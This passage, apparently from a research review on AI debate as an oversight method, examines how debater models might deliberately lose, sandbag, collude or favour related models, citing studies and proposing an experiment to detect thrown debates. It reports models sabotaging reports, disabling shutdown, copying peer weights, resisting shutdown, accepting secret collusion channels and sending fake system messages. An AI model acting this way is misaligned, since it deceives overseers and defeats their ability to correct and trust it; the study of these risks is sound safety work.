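The stronger economist could throw this debate without saying anything false. If it submits a set that isn't highlighted, it loses whenever the other economist has a highlighted one, and otherwise wins half the time. Averaged over the possible choices of highlighted sets, its chance of winning falls to about 36%.

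*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger guarantee. In its protocol, honesty is a *dominant strategy*, meaning it is best whatever the opponent does. Alice breaks a claim into smaller claims and says which of them are true. Bob either shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks a smaller claim at random for the next round. After a fixed number of rounds, a person checks the claim that remains.

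Suppose that Alice's claim is true if most published papers support it, and she says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at least a sixth of all the papers must be misreported, which is a quarter of those she listed as supporting it. Bob can therefore pick a listed paper at random and have at least a 1/4 chance of landing on a misreported one. In general, if the permitted sensitivity is ρ and there are d rounds, he exposes a false claim with probability at least

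ρ^(−d).

With ρ = 4 and three rounds this is 1/64, so about 300 repetitions give a 99% chance of exposing it at least once.

The proof allows Alice any strategy but assumes that Bob follows the protocol. If Bob wants to lose and knows which papers are misreported, he can pick an accurately reported one every time, so repeating the debate won't help. But Li and colleagues point out that Bob can make his random choice without knowing which of Alice's claims are false, as long as he understands the structure of her argument well enough to calculate the probabilities. Where that calculation is manageable, trusted software could make the choice for him, which would prevent him from throwing the debate. Alice could still throw a debate about a true claim by defending it badly.

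Debates with more than two agents introduce another problem. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) models a debate in which n agents know the correct answer to a question and state their answers in turn, each seeing the earlier ones. If they all agree, the human must accept their answer. Otherwise, they present evidence, the human picks an answer, and a randomly chosen agent among those that gave that answer wins. Agents mainly want to win, but they also care slightly about whether the human is right.

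With two possible answers, the result can depend on whether n is odd or even. Suppose that the agents slightly prefer the human to be wrong and the true answer is slightly easier to support:

- If n is even, the evidence settles a tie in favour of the truth. An agent that could break the balance does better by joining the true side, because it then shares the win with fewer others. Every agent anticipates this and gives the true answer.
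- If n is odd, there can be no tie. The last agent may face an even split and decide which side wins, and its slight preference then favours the false answer. Every agent anticipates this too and gives the false answer.

If the agents prefer the human to be right and the false answer is easier to support, the pattern reverses. In each case all the agents agree, so no debate takes place.

In Sornwanee's short paper, agents that each want to win can all give the same false answer without having agreed to do so, so unanimity among several debaters isn't good evidence that they are right. The results are better read as a warning than as a prediction, because they depend on small preferences and perfect foresight, and the paper doesn't analyse tournaments or collusion.

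### Debaters that hold back during training

Separate zero-sum rewards remove the reward for throwing a debate, but a model could have some other reason to lose. A model that wanted to stop training from changing it in a particular way could avoid the behaviour that leads to that change, which researchers call *exploration hacking*. For instance, a debater might never use a certain strong counterargument because winning with it would reinforce its use. The debater gives up reward to influence how training changes it, and the tournament's rules don't remove that motive.

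UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, makes this a central issue in its sketch of a safety case for debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one covers an AI system that does research inside an AI company, and it assumes that debate training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play. Supporting that assumption requires evidence that the debaters haven't left high-reward strategies unexplored. UK AISI says nobody yet knows how to get robust evidence of this, and it calls the problem a major gap.

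One of its early ideas is to sample many arguments from a trusted model to estimate how much reward the debater could have earned. Another is to keep one debater fixed and train its opponent further. If the fixed debater's reward doesn't fall much, that is some evidence that it wasn't holding back.

In self-play, win rates alone could fail to show that both copies of the model are avoiding the same argument. The judge would never hear that argument, but each copy would still win half of its debates, and training might appear to have settled.

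### What thrown debates do to accuracy

The effect on accuracy depends on which side throws. Suppose that the side with the correct answer normally wins 80% of debates, and that one side throws in 10% of them. The other 90% contribute 0.9 × 80% = 72 percentage points. The thrown debates add the following:

| Who throws | Points added | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always the truthful side | 0 | 72% |
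| Whichever side would have won | 2 | 74% |
| A random side | 5 | 77% |
| Always the side with the wrong answer | 10 | 82% |

In general, if a is the normal accuracy, f the fraction of debates thrown, and q the truthful side's share of the throws, accuracy becomes

a(1 − f) + f(1 − q).

Throwing lowers accuracy whenever q, the truthful side's share of the throws, is greater than 1 − a, where a is the normal accuracy of debate. Here, the truthful side only has to make a little over 20% of the throws. The more accurate debate normally is, the smaller the share needed to lower accuracy.

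A debater can distort a ranking without lowering accuracy. Suppose two equally good debaters hold 100 debates, and each defends the correct answer in 50. Each would normally win 40 debates on the correct side and 10 on the wrong side. If one deliberately loses ten debates it would have won while defending the correct answer, accuracy drops from 80% to 70%. If it instead loses the ten it would have won while defending the wrong answer, accuracy rises to 90%. Its ally gains ten wins either way, so the effect on the ranking is the same. An organiser who monitors only accuracy could therefore miss the manipulation or mistake it for an improvement.

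Repeating debates helps only if the throws are spread across questions. Suppose the truthful side throws 10% of the time, results are otherwise independent, and the organiser takes the majority verdict from 101 debates on each question. If the throws are random, the majority is almost always right. If they occur on the same 10% of questions every time, the majority is wrong on all of those questions, and accuracy can't rise above 90%. A debater that throws only on one subject could make every answer on that subject wrong while overall accuracy stayed high.

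## Evidence on deliberate losing and collusion by language models

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which language models throw debates to change a tournament ranking. Among the nearest studies, *Leaderboard Hacking* has voters manipulate the ranking while the models only answer questions. The models in *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) competed for a single winning place, under a rule that permanently removed the losers from the platform, but the study tested for excessive competition, the opposite of deliberate losing.

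Ordinary debate experiments were unlikely to reveal deliberate losing, because their instructions can rule it out. The prompt in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) makes winning the debaters' primary objective and forbids them to concede. A model that follows such a prompt tries to win every debate, so its record isn't evidence of what it would do if only its final rank counted.

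There is more evidence on the abilities a model would need to throw a debate. Most of it comes from other settings, and some of it applies to debate better than the rest.

### Losing on purpose and losing from weakness

Researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test *sandbagging*. Earlier work reviewed in *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that frontier models can sandbag selectively when instructed, and that some have done so as part of their own schemes. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that prompt cues about a test's consequences can induce sandbagging without special training. A tournament in which winning has a downside would supply such a cue.

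The effect depended on the task, though. In programming tasks, models wrote in their reasoning that they would underperform and then produced correct code anyway. The paper's explanation is that code has to run, which makes the intention harder to carry out. Debate probably lacks this protection, since a debater can underperform just by choosing a weaker point.

Small models seem to be bad at deliberately failing multiple-choice tests. On a question with four options, guessing succeeds 25% of the time, and a model can score well below that only if it recognises the right answer and avoids it. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) describes a pilot in which small models were told to do badly but didn't score significantly below chance in any of 12 comparisons. One of them, Llama-3-8B, followed the instruction by favouring certain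 positions in the list of options, regardless of the options' content.

Small models might still be able to throw a debate. Losing a debate on purpose takes less knowledge than failing a multiple-choice test on purpose, because random guesses still get some test questions right, whereas random arguments will almost always lose to a competent opponent. Deliberate losing is also harder to recognise in a debate. A test score far below chance reveals hidden knowledge, but a long run of lost debates may only mean that the debater is weak. *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that sandbagging can be measured only against a model's real capability, which may be unknown.

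Debates between copies of one model are an exception. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) uses the fact that each copy's chance of winning must be exactly 50%. If the organisers balance sides and speaking order, something other than ability must explain why one copy keeps losing to the other.

An unintentional drop in performance can look much like deliberate losing. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, asked four models the same subjective questions several times, sometimes reworded, and kept the 145 questions on which every model's answer was stable. The models then debated both sides of each question. All four had higher Elo ratings when they defended their original answer, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash did much worse when they argued against it.

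The models' arguments suggest that they did not hold back on the sides they disagreed with, although an organiser who saw only those ratings might suspect that they had. Carro and colleagues had GPT-5-chat compare each model's arguments for the two sides, without revealing which side the model favoured. It rated the arguments against the model's own view as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to cite more evidence and attack the opponent more.

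The judge may explain part of the gap. Across repeated simultaneous debates on a question, it chose the same side 84.5% of the time on average. Carro and colleagues think this suggests that its prior beliefs mattered a good deal. If those beliefs resembled the debaters', a model would win more often when it defended what it believed, however hard it tried on the other side. Detecting deliberate losing therefore requires comparing a debater's performance on the same side of the same question while changing only its incentive.

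### Favouring other models

Some models will protect another model without being told to. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. In two of the tests, the model had to grade a peer model's work. In one, the peer's financial results were bad enough to deserve the lowest grade, which would trigger its shutdown. In the other, the model scored 20 of the peer's answers, and an honest total would be too low to keep the peer in service.

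The prompt never mentioned protecting the peer. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026) that the models learned about the relationship from documents they came across during the task. All eight models protected peers, for example by introducing errors into their reports, disabling the shutdown process or copying the peer's weights elsewhere. They did so more often for peers that had cooperated with them before, at rates of up to 99%. That is the highest rate for any of these behaviours, so it shouldn't be read as the rate at which models inflate marks.

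An independent replication with five of the models found effects in the same direction as the original study in most tests, but not always of the same size. Its figures for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original's by more than 20 percentage points. The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low mark. Across the four models tested this way, protection for the human and for the AI didn't differ significantly.

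The behaviour looks more like reluctance to cause a peer serious harm than like loyalty among AIs. This matters for debate because the stakes vary between tournaments. A model that would save a peer from deletion may not help it move from fifth place to fourth. The marker also isn't competing, so inflating a mark doesn't hurt its own standing, which makes it more like a biased judge than a debater that gives up a win.

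Models can also become more protective of themselves when a peer is present. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* tested four models on shutdown decisions, with and without a peer in the story. With a peer, self-preservation rose from 1% to 43% for GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% for Gemini 3 Flash. Neither result suggests that these models would readily sacrifice their own place in a debate tournament for an ally.

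Fewer studies have examined how much a model will give up, which is what the selfishness parameter λ measures. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) comes closest. In one of its tests, a model's jobs fill a shared computing queue, so a second agent that arrives can't run anything. To help, the model has to pause or cancel some of its own jobs before a deadline. All five models in the study sometimes did this, Grok 4.3 most often and GPT-5.5 next.

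In another test, Claude Opus 4.8 monitored conversations between agents and could step in when one agent abused another, but doing so would leave a stated number of other conversations unreviewed. In the three conversations where that number affected its choice, it always stepped in when fewer than three others would go unreviewed, and did so less often as the number rose towards 200. The general pattern fits λ, but the model was giving up monitoring work rather than a chance of winning, so the result can't be turned into a value of λ.

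Cassel and colleagues also mention a real incident in which OpenAI's agents risked their own task scores to test techniques for other agents. They caution that these agents may have regarded the whole group as themselves. In a tournament, a debater could throw a debate for an ally either to help another agent or because it regards the ally as part of itself.

### Names, style and biased judges

In a purchasing task, Cassel and colleagues changed the model name shown to Claude without changing the model itself. Claude gave resources to GPT-5.5 in 51% of cases when it was labelled Opus 4.8, and to Opus 4.8 in 15% of cases when it was labelled GPT-5.5. The model's actual identity made no significant difference. If debaters behave the same way, removing names from a tournament would remove much of the favouritism.

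Hiding models' names might not remove all favouritism towards models from the same provider. *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) reports results from 999 games modelled on the television show *Survivor*. In each game, seven models with anonymised names talk in private, make speeches and vote one another out over five rounds. The eliminated players then choose the winner from the two finalists. Models were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist from their own provider than models from other providers were. The difference was largest for OpenAI finalists, at 15.7 points, and was not statistically significant for Anthropic finalists, at 3.7 points.

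These voters had already lost, so they gave up nothing by helping a relative. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a model would throw a debate it could still win. The preference does affect ratings, however. Murphy's rating method assumes that a model's skill doesn't depend on who else is playing, and he notes that the preference casts doubt on this assumption.

The voters may also have preferred speeches by models from their own family without recognising who wrote them. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that model judges give extra support to candidates from their own family. The judges also found their own family's answers more predictable, by 0.69 natural-log units per token, or about twice the probability for each token on average. Accounting for this predictability reduced the extra support by 61%. A preference for familiar wording could therefore produce results that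 look like an alliance, even if every debater was trying to win.

Not every study finds favouritism. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), agents traded and exchanged emails with one another. Under the study's main labels, sharing a provider made no significant difference to whether an email was misaligned. One of the two alternative sets of labels showed more misaligned emails between agents from the same provider, so the paper treats the question as unresolved.

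*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) may explain some of this variation. Chen gave agents arbitrary group labels and had them play ten rounds of a game in which they shared points. Agents favoured their own group because they had seen its members favour one another. When the history showed equal treatment, the favouritism almost disappeared, and when it showed members favouring the other group, the favouritism reversed. This held for all 15 OpenAI models in that test. A debater with no record of earlier debates would have no such behaviour to copy, but one that could read past results might learn that related models let each other win.

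Models' written reasons are of limited help in detecting this favouritism. Claude usually said it was maximising efficiency when it gave resources to peers labelled as Claude, and that it had to focus on its own task when it kept resources from peers labelled as another model. It seldom mentioned the peer's identity in its visible text. The programming results above show that a model's reasoning can reveal a plan to underperform, but an organiser can't rule out favouritism just because the reasoning doesn't mention it.

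### Accepting a secret alliance

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) tested whether models will join an alliance when offered one. In four-player games, an agent could accept a private channel to one other player or a set of secret hints shared with that player, and was told explicitly that this was unfair to the rest. An agent that accepted then chose a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner agreed too.

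Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools, the channel and the hints, at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. But when the offer used neutral wording and didn't mention unfairness, Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time, while Claude accepted the channel 100% of the time and the hints 49% of the time. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, followed the same pattern.

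The high acceptance rates may reflect a general tendency to accept tools more than a willingness to collude. Zeng and Rudzicz also offered fair tools, available to every player on equal terms. The ten models that had accepted the unfair tools accepted the fair ones at least 95% of the time, so the description made almost no difference. Claude refused both kinds. Of the twelve models, only Qwen accepted the fair tools and refused the unfair ones.

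Without the instruction to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1 accepted the hints 14% of the time instead of 100%, although it still always accepted the channel. Removing the instruction didn't change the behaviour of the eight open-weight models. Even when GPT-4.1 accepted the hints, only 3% of its offers led to a working alliance, because it chose Claude as its partner in 97% of those cases and Claude refused every invitation.

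Only four models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, played the games. In one of them, *Liar's Bar*, players put cards face down and say what they are, and the next player may challenge the claim. Allies received secret hints not to challenge each other, even when they suspected a bluff. This is similar to one side in a debate letting a false claim stand. The allies coordinated against the others, and a lasting gap in scores developed. But the allies got their plan from the hints, and neither game showed whether larger models would carry out such a plan.

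Models can also coordinate without a secret tool if the task makes cooperation look worthwhile. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had Gemini Pro agents bid for shares of a resource. Agents told to consider only the current round chose the bid that was best for themselves given the others' bids. In a ten-round version, agents were told that they would all gain if they all bid less, and two agents lowered their bids together until they nearly reached the best joint result.

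Because that prompt revealed the answer, the experiment is weak evidence about whether models would find it on their own. It does suggest that their behaviour depends on the period over which they are asked to maximise. Rewarding each debate resembles the single-round version, and rewarding final standings resembles the ten-round version.

According to Cassel and colleagues, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) found that groups of Claude agents colluded "almost immediately" once they had a private channel. The same agents sabotaged one another when their objectives conflicted, so their common origin didn't guarantee cooperation.

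### What keeps collusion going

An organiser who discovers collusion might remove the reward for it or replace one of the partners. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tested both remedies on pairs of agents that check each other's work on short programs. The rules allow an agent to accept its partner's work only after receiving a complete log of the checks. The logs are at least 2,000 characters long and each message can hold only 200, so an agent that follows the rules always rejects. But the agents earn 10 points for judging the work correctly, which usually means accepting it. Cahyono counted an episode as collusion when both agents accepted.

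He saved the history of 15 pairs for each of three models once both partners had accepted twice, then continued each history under different conditions. The percentages are the share of later episodes in which both still accepted:

| What changed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stopped, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
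| 10-point penalty, no explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stopped, both memories erased | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Replacing one agent with a fresh copy stopped the collusion only if the reward had stopped too. In that case, the remaining partner still accepted unverified work in 56–99% of its verdicts, depending on the model, but the newcomer never did. If the reward continued, the newcomer learned to accept unverified work too. Collusion returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs even when the newcomer was a different model from its partner.

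This kind of collusion differs from throwing a debate because neither partner gives anything up, no rival loses a place, and breaking a rule that nobody can follow may seem reasonable. When Cahyono removed the limit on message length, the agents dropped the shortcut they had got used to, read the full logs, and accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of work that he had made faulty.

The role of memory is more likely to carry over to debate. Two debaters that have learned to concede to each other may continue after the organisers change the rewards, but not if they have no record of earlier debates, so starting every debate without memory is a sensible precaution. The results also give reason to doubt that penalties will deter collusion. In theory, competitors weigh a penalty against what they gain by colluding, but a penalty as large as the reward had no significant effect on these agents until a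 message explained it, and even then two of the models mostly carried on.

Erasing memory helps only if debaters have no other way to communicate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents meant to be isolated had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board.

### An experiment that would fill the gap

The missing experiment needs to compare how a model debates when losing would benefit it with how the same model debates when losing wouldn't. Running whole tournaments until such situations arise would be expensive. Researchers could instead save a tournament just before its last debate and run that debate many times, much as Cahyono did with his saved histories.

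A suitable position comes from the earlier example, in which the top three of six strategies survive. With one debate left, B and C have four wins each, A and D have two each, and E and F have one each. The last debate is between A and B, which are related models. B survives whether it wins or loses, but A ties with D for the last surviving place unless B throws the debate.

B could be a large model and A a smaller one from the same family, so that B would normally win most of their debates. Four models from other developers would have played the earlier debates. The researchers would tell B the rules, the standings, its opponent's name and how it will be rewarded, but wouldn't mention losing on purpose. They also couldn't tell B that winning the debate is its main objective, because the experiment is meant to test whether B treats it that way.

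Reedi and colleagues kept the debate rules, the pairings and the number of rounds in their tournaments fixed and changed only how they computed the ratings. The same approach works here with rewards:

| Reward described to B | What B changes by throwing the debate to A |
|---|---|
| One point for each debate B wins | B loses a point |
| B's own final place | B drops from first to joint first |
| B's own survival, top three survive | Nothing for B, but A is sure to survive |
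| Average survival of A and B, top three survive | The average rises from 75% to 100% |
| Average survival of A and B, top four survive | Nothing, because both survive either way |

The last row is the control in which losing can't help. Its rules differ from those of the row above by only one number, so B's opponent, ability and liking for A can't explain a difference in B's results between the two. A model might also stop trying in the control because nothing is at stake. Comparing both rows with the first, where every win counts, would distinguish a debater that isn't trying from one that is trying to lose.

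To measure thrown debates, let w be B's share of wins when it has every reason to win, and w′ its share when losing would pay. If B throws a fraction f of the debates it would have won, then w′ = w(1 − f), so

f = 1 − w′/w.

Suppose B normally wins 80% of its debates against A, but only 72% when losing would help it. B then threw an estimated tenth of the debates it could have won. To have an 80% chance of detecting this drop at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 440 independent debates in each condition. If A were an identical copy of B, B would normally win only half of its debates, and detecting the same rate of throwing would take about 1,560 debates in each condition. An opponent that B usually beats is therefore the better choice, even though the baseline against a copy is known to be 50%. If B threw half of its winnable debates against a copy, about 55 debates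 in each condition would be enough.

The judges should come from model families that have no entrant in the debate, because a judge's preference for familiar wording could otherwise be mistaken for a throw. Each debate should also have several judges, since AI judges often disagree. The AI jury in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* was unanimous in only 38.3% of its decisions. Noisy judging hides throws because a debater loses some debates it argued well and wins some it argued badly.

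Some further conditions would make the results easier to interpret:

- B receives an explicit instruction to lose. If its share of wins doesn't fall, either B can't throw a debate or the judges can't tell, and a null result elsewhere means little.
- A stranger takes A's place in the standings, with the same number of wins. If B concedes just as often, it is being generous and not loyal to its family.
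- A keeps its place but appears under another developer's name, or under none. This separates the effect of the name from that of the style.
- The entries that don't survive are deleted instead of merely ranked lower. The peer-preservation results suggest that this could matter more than family.

The researchers should also read some of the debates that B lost. In the queue test by Cassel and colleagues, agents that had been refused space sometimes sent fake system messages telling the other agent to cancel its jobs. The targets generally saw through them, but a debater that was fooled by such a message would lose without intending to.

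The same design could estimate λ. Suppose A gains 10 points for winning the last debate and B loses a stated number of points for losing it. If B throws the debate when it would lose 1 point but refuses when it would lose 2, it has accepted a joint gain of 9 for the 1 point it gave up and turned down a joint gain of 8 for 2 points, or 4 per point. Its λ then lies between 4 and 9, and an organiser could use that range to judge whether a rule built for λ = 2 is safe with that model. The value might differ for real chances of winning, so the test would be worth repeating with those.

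A lone debater needs a separate test because it loses for its own benefit. The researchers could use the group-stage example, in which X benefits from finishing second because it then avoids Y, the only qualifier that can beat it. In the control, X would usually beat both qualifiers from the other group, so neither route would be easier. The researchers could run the test first with a written explanation of how the bracket works out, then without it. If X loses on purpose only with the explanation, it is willing to lose but fails to plan the loss unaided.

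These tests would show what finished models do when they can read the rules, but not whether training teaches them to lose. An easy first step would be to run DebateQD with a single cutoff for all families and let every debater see the standings and its opponent's family. Some of the starting instructions would tell a debater to lose to members of its own family once its own survival is safe. If those instructions spread over the generations, but didn't spread in a second run that hid the standings and families, selection would be favouring thrown debates.
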